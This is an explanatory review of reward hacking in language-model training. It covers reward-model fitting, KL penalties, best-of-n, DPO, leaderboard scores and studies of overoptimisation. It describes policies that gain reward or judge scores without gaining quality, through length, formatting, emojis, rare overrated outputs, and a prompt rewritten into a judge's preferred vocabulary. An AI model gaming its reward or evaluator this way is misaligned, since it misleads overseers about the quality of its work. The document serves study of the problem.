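# Reward hacking of learned reward models, and where legitimate optimisation ends

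## How preferences become a reward or a ranking

In language model training, reward hacking means gaining a high score by exploiting errors in the score instead of doing what the score's designers wanted. Scores from reward models are especially vulnerable to this. A reward model is trained on comparisons between outputs to give each output a number. Developers use reward models because nobody can write down a formula for a good summary or a helpful answer, but most people can pick the better of two answers. Training then pushes a language model towards outputs that the reward model scores highly. Public chatbot leaderboards turn votes into scores in much the same way, and developers compete for places on them.

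The method spread because it works. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied it to OpenAI's GPT-3. Human raters preferred the outputs of the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model, InstructGPT, to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters.

### From a choice to a score

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) takes its running example from PRISM, a dataset of conversations that 1,500 people in 75 countries had with 21 language models. A user asks whether the model knows who the South African president is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma". Another answers that, as of its last update, the president is Cyril Ramaphosa, and adds that political positions change and the user should check a recent source. The user prefers the second answer.

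Each comparison records only a prompt, two outputs and which output the user preferred. The user may have liked the correct name, the caveat or simply the longer reply, and a single comparison cannot distinguish between these reasons.

To build a reward model, developers usually take a language model, remove the layer that predicts the next word and put in its place a layer that produces one number, the score r. They then assume that scores and choices are linked by the Bradley-Terry formula:

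P(a beats b) = sigmoid(r(a) − r(b)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Zermelo introduced the formula in 1929 and Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952, according to *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024). Two outputs with equal scores each win half the time. A lead of 1 point means a 73% chance of winning, a lead of 2 means 88%, and a lead of 3 means 95%. So if the reward model gives the Ramaphosa answer 2 and the Zuma answer 0, it predicts that 88% of choices will go to Ramaphosa. Scores of 102 and 100 would give the same prediction, because only the difference between the scores matters. Developers therefore have to choose where to put zero. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) shifted their scores so that human-written reference summaries averaged zero.

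Training adjusts the reward model to make the human choices as probable as possible, by minimising the loss −log sigmoid(r(winner) − r(loser)) across all comparisons. The loss is 0.13 when the winner scores 2 points above the loser and 2.13 when it scores 2 points below. Ouyang and colleagues had about 40 contractors rank four to nine outputs at a time across 33,000 prompts, which gave 6 to 36 pairs per ranking.

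People often disagree about these choices. In that project, labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Reward models trained on some of the labellers predicted those labellers' choices with 72.4% accuracy, and the choices of labellers left out of training with 69.6%. A single score for everybody probably can't do much better. But the standard formula treats disagreement as noise around a shared judgement, and Liu and colleagues warn that this can bias the score when raters want different things.

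### From a score to a trained model

In the next stage, people no longer judge the outputs. The language model being trained is called the policy, and it defines a probability distribution over outputs for each prompt. It starts as a copy of the base policy, normally a model that developers have already fine-tuned on human-written demonstrations. The policy produces an answer, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts probability towards answers that score well. The usual algorithm has been proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how far each update can move the policy. Ouyang and colleagues used 31,000 prompts at this stage, none of them with human labels. The algorithm increases a proxy reward, which stands in for what people would have chosen.

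Developers rarely maximise the score alone. They subtract a penalty for moving away from the base policy:

maximise the average of r(x, y) − β × KL(policy, base policy)

Here x is the prompt and y the output. The KL divergence is the average, over the policy's own outputs, of log(policy probability / base probability). It is zero when the two policies are identical. If the policy is 500 times as likely as the base policy to give an output, that output's log ratio is 6.2, and the penalty lowers its reward by 6.2 × β points. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes an early use of this penalty on a language model, with β either held constant or adjusted during training to reach a chosen divergence. According to Stiennon and colleagues, the penalty deters the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer and keeps it near the outputs on which the reward model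 was trained.

This objective has an exact solution, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, take from earlier work:

optimal policy(y given x) = base policy(y given x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the sum that makes the probabilities add up to one. The best policy, in other words, is the base policy with every output reweighted by an exponential of its score, and β sets how sharply. To see what that does, add a third answer to the South African question: a long and flattering one that the base policy gives once in a thousand tries, and that the reward model, with nothing like it in its training data, wrongly scores at 8. With invented but consistent numbers, the optimum looks like this:

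| | "Jacob Zuma" (score 0) | Ramaphosa, with caveat (score 2) | Long and flattering (score 8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 69.9% | 30.0% | 0.1% |
| β = 4 | 58.2% | 41.2% | 0.6% |
| β = 2 | 44.5% | 52.0% | 3.5% |
| β = 1 | 11.9% | 37.6% | 50.6% |
| β = 0.5 | under 0.1% | 0.2% | 99.8% |

A high β loses much of the benefit of the reward model's correct scores. At β = 4, the wrong president is still the most common answer. Lowering β to 2 raises the probability of the good answer most. Lowering it further concentrates the policy on the output with the highest score, even if that output was rare in the base model or its score is wrong. An output with a base probability of zero stays at zero for any β, but language models give almost no output a probability of exactly zero.

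Real training only approximates this optimum. Z(x) is a sum over every possible output, and estimating it takes a lot of computation, so developers move towards the optimum in small steps and stop before reaching it.

### Other ways to optimise a learned preference

The simplest alternative is best-of-n, which leaves the policy unchanged. A developer draws n outputs for a prompt, scores them all with the reward model and keeps the highest-scoring one. This works with almost any model, but it finds answers that the reward model overrates as efficiently as it finds good ones. The overrated answer in the table would appear in 1% of batches of 10 draws, 9.5% of batches of 100 and 63% of batches of 1,000, and it would be selected every time it appeared. Liu and colleagues also note that a larger n makes it easier to find outputs that exploit the reward model's mistakes.

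Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, removes the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues turned the optimum above round, so that the reward is written in terms of the policy:

r(x, y) = β × log(policy probability / base probability) + β × log Z(x)

Z(x) is hard to compute, but it depends only on the prompt. Both outputs in a comparison share a prompt, and the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between their scores, so Z(x) cancels. A developer can then compute the loss directly from the policy, the base policy and the list of human choices. Each training step makes the preferred output more likely and the rejected one less likely, with more weight on pairs that the policy currently orders wrongly. Training requires no reinforcement learning loop and no sampling.

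DPO can still be exploited, because the policy doubles as an implicit reward model, fitted to the same comparisons under the same Bradley-Terry assumption. Rafailov and colleagues reported that DPO matched or outperformed PPO on sentiment control, summarisation and dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. Liu and colleagues read the later theory as more mixed, with explicit reward models at an advantage where data are scarce or the assumptions fail.

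Developers can also replace the human with an AI judge, a language model that scores or compares outputs, sometimes using a rubric (a written list of what to look for). In Constitutional AI, an early example from 2022, a model writes two responses, an AI evaluator picks one using a set of written principles, and the choices train a reward model or the policy itself. Humans only have to write the principles. Liu and colleagues cite results in which AI feedback matched human feedback on summarisation and dialogue at much lower cost. However, any bias in the judge passes into the training target. For some tasks, such as mathematics and coding, a program can check the answer, so no learned preference is necessary. These checks measure correctness but reveal little about tone, safety or helpfulness.

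### From votes to a ranking

The same formula produces a leaderboard when it is applied to chatbots instead of outputs. The best-known such leaderboard, Chatbot Arena, opened in April 2023. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Chatbot Arena*. A visitor types any prompt, two anonymous models answer, and the visitor votes for one of them, for a tie or for "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. Its designers chose pairwise votes because they saw no way to hold so many visitors to a consistent grading rubric.

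Each chatbot m gets one number, s(m), and the probability that m beats m' is sigmoid(s(m) − s(m')). The fit is the same as for a reward model, except that a reward model scores each output to each prompt, whereas the leaderboard gives each chatbot a single score for all prompts. At first the site used Elo, a closely related rating system from chess. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) points out that standard Elo assumes a player's performance changes over time, which calls for an update after each game. A released chatbot mostly stays the same, so it makes more sense to fit all the votes at once. A tie usually counts as half a win for each side, as in *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026), where the verdicts can come from either humans or an AI judge.

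Leaderboards then rescale the scores to resemble chess ratings. *ArtifactArena* (2026), a tournament between artefacts that AI models built, multiplies each score by 400/ln 10, or about 174, and adds 1000. If chatbot A wins 640 of 1,000 votes against chatbot B, the odds are 1.78 to 1, the score difference is 0.58, and A leads by 100 points. A lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1, or winning 91% of votes.

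Published conversions from points to win probabilities disagree, however. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026), in a case study of Arena, treats a 400-point lead as a 73% chance of winning and a 100-point lead as 56%. Arena says it multiplies the coefficients by 400 and adds 1000, which would support that reading if the coefficients are in natural-log units. The chatbots rank in the same order either way, but a claim that one of them "wins 64% of the time" depends on which conversion is used.

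The company that now runs the site counts more than 82 million votes. Under Arena's policy as of April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, a model needs at least 1,000 votes to be listed, and the fit reweights votes so that models gain no advantage from appearing more often. The site shows a rank spread next to each rank, which gives the best and worst places compatible with the statistical uncertainty.

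Developers can treat the resulting score as a target and raise it by familiar methods. The policy also lets them test several unreleased variants under anonymous labels and see the results privately. A developer who then releases the top scorer is doing best-of-n with whole models instead of single answers. Since July 2026, the two uses of the formula have been combined. According to Arena's *Product Changelog*, a feature called AutoEvals ranks models with reward models built on millions of the site's votes, so a developer who optimises for that ranking is optimising against a reward model.

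### Why the scores fail on unfamiliar outputs

Preference data constrain a reward model's scores only for answers similar to those that raters compared. In the simplest version that Liu and colleagues give, the reward is a weighted sum of features that a language model extracts from the text, 4,096 of them for one mid-sized model. If the answers in each compared pair never differed in some feature, the data don't determine its weight. If raters tended to prefer the longer answer, a fitted weight on length keeps adding reward for answers far longer than any they read.

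A reward model can remain accurate on unfamiliar subject matter. Stiennon and colleagues trained one on summaries of Reddit posts and tested it on summaries of news articles, where it agreed with human choices 66.5% of the time; humans agreed with each other 66.9% of the time. But nobody had selected those news summaries for high scores, which is what optimisation does. Among outputs of equal quality, the one with the top score is the one whose score errs most in its favour, so a reward model can be accurate on average and still be badly wrong about the outputs a policy ends up producing.

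Fresh comparisons on the policy's new outputs would fill some of the gaps. Ouyang and colleagues describe repeating this process, though most of their comparisons came from models that had not yet gone through reinforcement learning. The KL penalty helps by keeping the policy close to the base policy, but it contains no information about where the reward model errs. Experiments are therefore needed to find out how much optimisation a given reward model can take. When Stiennon and colleagues optimised summaries more and more strongly against a reward model, raters liked the summaries more at first and then less.

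## How optimisation separates the score from quality

A policy with only three possible outputs can reproduce the rise and fall that Stiennon and colleagues saw in their summaries. Gans (2026) describes one in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*. Two ordinary outputs each have a base probability of 0.49, and a third has 0.02. Their true quality, the chance that a user would find them acceptable, is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 respectively. The reward model scores each output as 0.6 times its quality plus 0.4 times a spurious score for some feature that raters happened to reward but that has no value in itself. To simplify the arithmetic, Gans sets the spurious scores to 0, 0 and 1.

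Before any optimisation, average quality is 0.49 × 0.9 + 0.49 × 0.6 + 0.02 × 0.4 = 0.743. The rewards are 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64, so the worst output has the highest score. Reweighting the base probabilities by exp(reward / β), as in the South African example, gives these shares at β = 0.1:

- first output: 0.49 × e^5.4 = 108.5, which is 78.4% of the total
- second output: 0.49 × e^3.6 = 17.9, or 13.0%
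- third output: 0.02 × e^6.4 = 12.0, or 8.7%

Average quality rises to 0.784 × 0.9 + 0.130 × 0.6 + 0.087 × 0.4 = 0.818. With β at 0.02, the exponents become 27, 18 and 32. The third output's weight is (0.02 / 0.49) × e^5 times the first's, or about 6 times, and the second has almost none. The policy produces the third output 85.8% of the time, and average quality falls to 0.471.

| | First output | Second output | Third output | KL divergence | Average reward | Average quality |
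|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 49.0% | 49.0% | 2.0% | 0 | 0.454 | 0.743 |
| β = 0.2 | 67.8% | 27.6% | 4.6% | 0.10 | 0.495 | 0.794 |
| β = 0.1 | 78.4% | 13.0% | 8.7% | 0.32 | 0.525 | 0.818 |
| β = 0.05 | 75.2% | 2.1% | 22.7% | 0.81 | 0.559 | 0.780 |
| β = 0.02 | 14.2% | under 0.1% | 85.8% | 3.05 | 0.626 | 0.471 |

Reward rises in every row. Quality rises mainly because the policy produces the second output less often, and the reward model correctly scores that output below the first. Once the second output has almost disappeared, the policy can raise the reward further only by replacing the first output, which is the best, with the third, which is the worst. A test on the base policy's outputs would give little warning of this, because reward and quality are positively correlated across those outputs and only 4% of random pairs contain the third output.

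With Gans's original spurious scores of 0.2, 0.3 and 1.0, the third output is only 0.02 ahead of the first. Quality is still 0.850 at β = 0.02 but drops to 0.555 at β = 0.005. A smaller error delays the drop, but as β approaches zero, quality falls to 0.4 in both cases.

### The curve in real language models

Tracing this curve in a real language model would take a great many human judgements, because researchers have to measure quality again at every level of optimisation. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human judges with a reward model. They used the 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project as their gold reward and labelled 100,000 comparisons with it. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each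 proxy, by best-of-n or by PPO, and recorded the gold reward as optimisation increased. The models belong to the GPT-3 generation, but later work still builds on these curves.

Gold reward typically rose, peaked and fell while the proxy reward kept rising. Write d for the square root of the KL divergence from the base policy, and set the gold reward to zero at the start. Two formulas then fitted the results:

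best-of-n: gold reward = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold reward = d(α − β log d)

Here α and β are constants fitted to the data, and this β is unrelated to the penalty weight. Roughly, α sets how much optimisation helps at first, and β sets how fast that benefit shrinks.

Gold reward peaks where its slope with respect to d is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/(2β), with a height of α²/(4β), and the gain is gone by d = α/β. For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β log d − β, so the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1), with a height of β × e^(α/β − 1), and the gain is gone by d = e^(α/β). KL divergence is d², so the gain is gone at 4 times the peak's KL divergence for best-of-n and about 7.4 times for reinforcement learning.

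Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from results up to 1,000 draws, and it then predicted the gold reward well up to 60,000. For the KL divergence of best-of-n, they used its upper bound, log n − (n − 1)/n, which gives 1.4 for 10 draws, 5.9 for 1,000 and 10.0 for 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula is less reliable near the start of optimisation, where it implies an infinitely steep rise, as they acknowledge.

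Larger reward models could be optimised further before quality began to fall. Both constants changed smoothly with the number of parameters, except that for reinforcement learning a single value of α fit every size and only β shrank as the models grew. A small drop in β moves the peak a long way. In an invented example with α at 1, reducing β from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from a KL divergence of 7.4 to 20 and raises its height from 1.36 to 1.79.

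More data also helped, though Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Training on the same comparisons four times made no difference, but training on four times as many different comparisons clearly did.

A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimisation than the 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started from a higher level. However, its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold rewards was almost the same. Adding a KL penalty did not improve the gold reward at any given divergence, and acted like stopping the training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this last result may depend on their training settings.

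KL divergence is also a poor measure for comparing methods. Reinforcement learning moved much further from the base policy than best-of-n for the same gain. When the results were plotted against the proxy reward instead, the two methods looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached the higher peak.

The curves are averages over many prompts, and the results for single prompts are far less regular. One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of 10 draws was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a description of a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. The best of 30,000 was a definition of a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55. That is higher than the score for the sponge, which is the right answer, so the gold reward also makes mistakes. The experiment compares the proxy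 only with the gold reward, so it doesn't measure how far the gold reward departs from human judgement.

### Noise, unfamiliar outputs and the amount of data

Random error in the proxy doesn't necessarily make quality fall. Suppose the proxy reward equals the gold reward plus independent noise, where the gold reward and the noise are both normally distributed. Each extra point of proxy reward then brings, on average, Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise)) points of gold reward. If the two variances are equal, half of each gain in proxy reward is noise on average, but the expected gold reward keeps rising as the proxy reward rises.

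Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the fall mostly to unfamiliar outputs, where features such as length no longer correlate with quality. On this reading, noise reduces α, and failure on unfamiliar outputs produces most of the β term. This is an interpretation of two fitted constants, and the experiments did not measure the two kinds of error separately.

The formula also gives a rough estimate of how much retraining helps. If developers cover the same total distance d in k stages, training a new reward model on fresh comparisons at each stage, the formula predicts an extra βd log k of gold reward. This assumes that the constants stay the same from stage to stage and that the distances add up, neither of which Gao and colleagues tested.

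*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) treats optimisation as picking the best of many outputs using only M comparisons, where the outputs' gold rewards follow a normal distribution. The achievable gain grows roughly as √min(K, log M), where K is the KL divergence from the base policy. Moving further from the base policy can therefore increase the gain until K reaches about log M. Beyond that point, the comparisons allow no further gain, and a policy that keeps moving risks overoptimisation.

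Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. As the number of training comparisons, M, rose from 600 to 300,000, the highest gold reward that best-of-n could reach closely followed √log M, with an R² of 0.992 for the smallest proxy. Plain log M fitted that proxy almost as well, at 0.990, so the evidence that growth is slow is stronger than the evidence for its exact form. Multiplying the data by 500 raises √log M only from 2.5 to 3.6. They have not yet tested the result with human preferences or with a policy trained by reinforcement learning.

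### When the curve has another shape

Quality need not rise and then fall as optimisation increases, and best-of-n shows why. Suppose we rank the base policy's outputs by proxy reward, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. A single draw is equally likely to land anywhere on this scale, and the best of n draws tends to land closer to the top as n grows. The effect on quality therefore depends on how quality varies along the scale. If quality equals rank, except that the top 1% of outputs are worthless, average quality is 0.49 with one draw, 0.81 with 10, 0.36 with 100 and almost zero with 1,000. If quality equalled rank for the top 1% too, average quality would keep rising.

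Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, use this scale to distinguish four outcomes of stronger selection. Quality can improve throughout, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then rise. They reserve the term "reward hacking" for the rise and fall, and call the reverse "reward grokking". Under their theorem, any bounded measure of quality has at most one turning point for best-of-n and similar methods.

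That claim seems too broad. If the example is changed so that the highest-scoring 0.001% of outputs are perfect, quality climbs to 0.81 at 10 draws, drops below 0.01 at 700 and is back near 1 at a million. The four outcomes cover best-of-n when quality changes direction at most once as the score rises. If it changes direction more often, a developer who stops at the first peak may miss a higher one.

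The rise and fall occurs in practice. In *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), the accuracy of standard best-of-n on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, first improved with more draws and then declined. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) finds reward hacking under selection in models that turn images and instructions into a robot's actions. Choosing candidates at random, but favouring those with high scores, helped modestly there, though too weak a preference for high scores lost most of the benefit of selection.

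Some reward model errors do no harm. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives the example of a reward model that overrates every output by the same amount. This model still ranks all outputs correctly, so best-of-n picks the same ones as it would with the true reward. The KL-penalised optimum doesn't change either, because the constant cancels when the probabilities are normalised.

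This case counts against the stronger claims that reward hacking is unavoidable. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) describe reward hacking as the inevitable result of compressing many-sided human values into a simple score and optimising that score. Compression gives some good and bad outputs the same score, and optimisation can then favour whichever is easier to produce. But as Wahi points out, a single number can still rank outputs in the order that matters for a particular task. Harm requires both errors that favour worse outputs and an optimiser that can reach those outputs.

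Quality can also level off. In Aouad and colleagues' theory, the ideal proxy gives each output its expected gold reward given the comparisons. A policy's expected gold reward then equals its expected proxy reward no matter how hard developers optimise, so one can't fall while the other rises. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) reports a plateau in practice.

### Errors that defeat a KL penalty

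The frequency of very large errors matters as well as where errors occur. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) compares light-tailed errors, where very large values are extremely rare, with heavy-tailed errors, where they are more common. With heavy-tailed errors, some policies earn arbitrarily high reward under a KL penalty but are no better than the base policy.

The weakness comes from the logarithm in the KL divergence. Suppose that the reward model overrates an output by t points or more with probability 1/t². Outputs overrated by a million points then appear once in a trillion draws. A policy that gives such outputs 0.1% of the time, and otherwise behaves as before, gains at least 1,000 points of reward for a KL divergence of about 0.02. Outputs overrated by a billion points, given 0.01% of the time, bring at least 100,000 points for a divergence of only 0.003.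 No fixed penalty weight can stop this, and average quality hardly moves, because almost all the outputs are the same as before. (A chi-squared penalty, which depends on the probability ratio itself, would come to about a million for the first of these policies.)

If errors instead follow a standard normal distribution, a policy with 0.1% of its outputs overrated by 1,000 points would gain about 1 point of reward, at a KL divergence of about 500. Kwa and colleagues show that with light-tailed errors, the optimal policies reach arbitrarily high quality as developers relax the KL penalty. They also measured the tails of existing reward models and found them consistent with light-tailed error, so the catastrophic case they describe is mainly a risk with future sources of reward.

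But light tails alone are not enough. The errors in the three-output example have very light tails, since none exceeds 0.4 points, yet quality still falls by more than a third from the base policy's level. The worst output has the largest overestimate, so the favourable result must also depend on other conditions, such as errors being independent of quality.

If the reward model's error varies by at most W points across outputs, KL divergence limits how much the gap between average proxy reward and average quality can grow. Wahi notes that the increase is at most W × √(KL / 2). In the three-output example, W is 0.6, so at a divergence of 0.32 the gap can grow by at most 0.24. The bound is often loose, and it does not determine whether quality improves.

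### Direct preference optimisation and rubrics

The quality of policies trained with DPO can also peak and then fall as optimisation continues. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found overoptimisation with DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, in models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters. They measured quality by GPT-4's choices between outputs. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted the resulting win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. But a quadratic in d, the form of the best-of-n formula, fitted about as well, so it is unclear from these data which of the two curves is better.

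Response length seemed a likely cause of the overoptimisation, because smaller models and models held closer to the base policy relied more on simple features such as length. Correcting the training objective for length changed the trade-off between KL divergence and win rate, but it did not fix the overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

A written rubric does not prevent the problem either. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained the model Qwen3-8B on medical prompts, with GPT-4o mini marking each answer against a list of criteria. Every 20 training steps, they tested the model on HealthBench-Hard, a separate set of 1,000 prompts with rubrics written by physicians. GPT-4o mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, both graded the test answers. The stronger judge costs 20 times as much, so they used it only for these tests.

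The two scores rose together until about step 240, when the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2%. The training judge's score then kept rising to 72%, while the stronger judge's fell to about 28%, widening the gap from 29 to 44 points. In a second experiment, on science questions, the stronger judge's score fell much further, from 67.5% to about 46% at step 600. These declines were not visible in the training reward, which averaged 98% late in the medical run.

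The gold reward here is also an AI judge, and its score on the medical questions fell by only about 3 points. Yang and colleagues argue that a fixed bias in either judge would shift its curve up or down, but could not make one score fall while the other rises. They concede that a bias that changes with the policy's answers could. The larger fall on the science questions makes that explanation less likely, though ruling it out would take human grading. Randomly leaving criteria out of the reward, the paper's proposed remedy, reduced the decline.

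### Weights, selection and prompts

Developers can pursue a score by changing a model's weights through training, by selecting among its outputs or by rewriting its prompt. Wahi compares all three and finds no fixed order from least to most dangerous, even though training can change the model most.

Training can make a model frequently produce outputs that the base policy almost never gives. Selection can return only outputs sampled from the base policy, and fixing the number of samples caps its KL divergence from that policy. Limiting a prompt's length gives no comparable guarantee, because one added line can change a model's behaviour more than a page of text.

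Wahi illustrates the comparison with a policy that has five possible outputs and an average quality of 0.31 before optimisation. An exact reweighting of the outputs represents training, and a more restricted one represents prompting. No language model is involved. One faulty reward model overrates two rare outputs, and another overrates the most common output, which is worthless. Wahi's formulas give these values for average quality:

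| | Rare outputs overrated: best quality reached | Rare outputs overrated: quality at strongest setting | Common output overrated: quality at strongest setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.09 |
| Selection, up to 4,096 draws | 0.68 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Prompt | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.04 |

The restricted method is the safest when overrated outputs are rare, because it can't concentrate on them. The restriction gives no protection when these outputs are already common, because all three methods then find them. The ranking at the strongest settings also depends on where each range happens to stop, so the table doesn't show that selection is generally worse than training.

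A policy's distance from the base policy also doesn't determine how much undeserved reward it earns. In another of Wahi's examples, the base policy produces three worthless outputs with equal probability, and the proxy gives one of them a point. A policy that favours one of the other two outputs, at a KL divergence of 0.28 from the base policy, earns less undeserved reward than the base policy, while one that shifts towards the overrated output earns more at a divergence of only 0.013.

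Wahi also cites a production case involving prompts. An automated process was revising a prompt to raise its score from an AI judge, which checked, among other things, whether the model's stated reasons matched the expected ones. One revision raised the pass rate on that check from 23.1% to 80.0% by adopting the judge's preferred vocabulary. The system's actual job was to identify defects, and its precision at that stayed the same. This is a single incident from Wahi's own earlier work, with no full curve or controlled comparison, but it shows how little a prompt has to change to raise a score without improving the result. A developer could have read the revised text line by line, but someone looking only at the pass rate would have thought the prompt had improved.

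## What reward models and AI judges overpay for

Some features of an answer raise its score more than they raise its quality. A reward model learns many of these from its training comparisons. Suppose that when only one of two answers has bullet points, raters pick it 60% of the time, and that the reward model detects no other difference between the answers. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, having bullet points then adds log(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.41, to an answer's score. The model would add the same amount if raters didn't care about bullet points and picked those answers only because careful writers tended to use them.

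Optimisation amplifies this mild preference. In the KL-penalised optimum, an extra 0.41 points of reward multiplies the odds of bullet points by 1.5^(1/β). If 10% of the base policy's answers have bullet points, the share rises to 14% at β = 1 and 86% at β = 0.1, even though raters chose the answer without them in four comparisons out of ten. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) lists length, markdown formatting and emojis among the features that policies exploit.

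Reward models can also inherit biases from the language models they are built from. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, studied ten leading reward models based on Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. They had each model score every word or word fragment in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" In earlier work, a Gemma-based model had given its top scores to variations of "Love" and a Llama-based one to variations of "Freedom", although the same developer had trained both on the same comparisons. Across 54 versions of the prompt, Llama-based models favoured words about individual achievement and Gemma-based models favoured words about relationships. The probabilities that the original language models gave these words already differed in the same way.

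Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models from both bases with the same data and settings. With 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed early in training but stopped narrowing about a third of the way through. It took roughly 100,000 comparisons to close most of the gap, and even that many did not close the one between a model based on Alibaba's Qwen and the other two. These results show that two reward models can learn from the same raters and still reward different things. They are not yet evidence of an exploit, because neither "love" nor "freedom" is a wrong answer.

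### How much of the gain is real

Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a policy's reward comes from such errors in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*. The title borrows from economics, where a firm seeks rent if it extracts income through a regulator without producing anything of value. In this analogy, the policy is the firm and the proxy reward model is the regulator.

They built policies and proxy reward models from three families of small language models: Qwen3, Llama 3.2 and OLMo 2. Each of the three base policies generated a third of the answers in the training comparisons. The gold reward, which determined the winner of each comparison, was the average score of two 8-billion-parameter reward models, one based on Qwen and the other on Llama. Two AI judges from the Gemma family agreed with the gold reward on 85% and 86% of test pairs.

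When each proxy was trained on 20,000 comparisons, the Qwen-based one predicted 87% of held-out choices and the other two about 79%. A better proxy is harder to exploit, so this gap would have confounded the comparison between families. For the main experiments, Wang and colleagues therefore trained the Qwen-based proxy on only 3,000 comparisons, which lowered its accuracy to the level of the others. As a result, differences between the proxies may reflect the amount of training data as well as the family.

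They put all scores on a common scale, in standard deviations of the base policies' outputs, and defined two quantities:

rent = proxy reward − gold reward

capture index = 1 − (gain in gold reward / gain in proxy reward)

If training raises the proxy reward by 2 standard deviations and the gold reward by 1.2, the capture index is 0.4, meaning 40% of the proxy gain is not matched by a gain in gold reward. An index of 0 means the gold reward rose as much as the proxy reward, and an index above 1 means the gold reward fell.

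The reinforcement learning runs paired Qwen and Llama policies with Qwen-based and Llama-based proxies, using three runs of 600 steps for each pairing. OLMo models appeared only in the best-of-n experiments. Without audits, which the paper tests separately, 41% to 66% of the final proxy gain had no gold reward behind it:

| Policy | Proxy reward model | Capture index | Average answer length at the end | Excess rent linked to length |
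|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Qwen-based | 0.41 | 420 tokens | 22% |
| Qwen | Llama-based | 0.43 | 847 tokens | 30% |
| Llama | Qwen-based | 0.61 | 308 tokens | 14% |
| Llama | Llama-based | 0.66 | 553 tokens | 22% |

These percentages are averages over all of training, and rent made up a larger share of the later gains. In the first run with a Qwen policy and a Qwen-based proxy, the capture index was 0.07 at step 50 and 0.39 at the end. Gold reward peaked at step 370 and then stayed flat, so almost all the proxy reward gained after that was rent. Quality hardly fell in any pairing, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the KL penalty. A single exploratory run with a weaker penalty lost slightly more quality.

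They attribute the Llama policies' higher index to a weaker base policy, which limited the real quality that training could reach. But the Llama policies also ended further from their base policy, which could explain some of the difference. Their KL divergences were 179 and 261, compared with 112 and 119 for the Qwen policies.

Training the proxy on more data reduced the problem considerably. With best-of-64, the average capture index fell from 0.42 for proxies trained on 5,000 comparisons to 0.25 for 20,000 and 0.17 for 80,000. Whether the proxy and the model answering came from the same family mattered much less. Proxies scored answers from their own family about 0.1 standard deviations too high, but this bias was present before optimisation, and optimisation did not inflate scores more with a related proxy than with an unrelated one.

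All the trained policies and proxies have 1 to 2 billion parameters, and the prompts are all in English. The percentages may be quite different for the much larger models that companies deploy.

### Formatting, length and style

To find out what made up the excess rent, Wang and colleagues wrote programs that each deleted one feature from an answer and left the rest unchanged, then scored the answer again. With the Qwen-based proxy, deleting the formatting removed 35% of the excess rent for the Qwen policy and 8% for the Llama policy. With the Llama-based proxy, it removed at most 4% for either policy, and lists of outside resources accounted for about 5%.

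The Qwen policy learnt to exploit formatting during training. At step 100, deleting the formatting still increased the rent. Selecting the best of 256 answers from the base policy produced no rent from formatting.

Making all eight deletions together removed between 6% and 30% of the excess, less than deleting formatting alone removed in one pairing. This is partly because the features overlap. In most pairings, the gold reward also gave some features, such as concluding summaries, more credit than the proxy did, so deleting them increased the excess.

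Answers also grew from an initial average of about 220 tokens. Wang and colleagues estimated the effect of length by comparing answers to the same prompt from different runs at the same training step. The resulting shares, in the table above, are correlational and overlap with formatting. Surface features and length together account for at most half of the excess rent.

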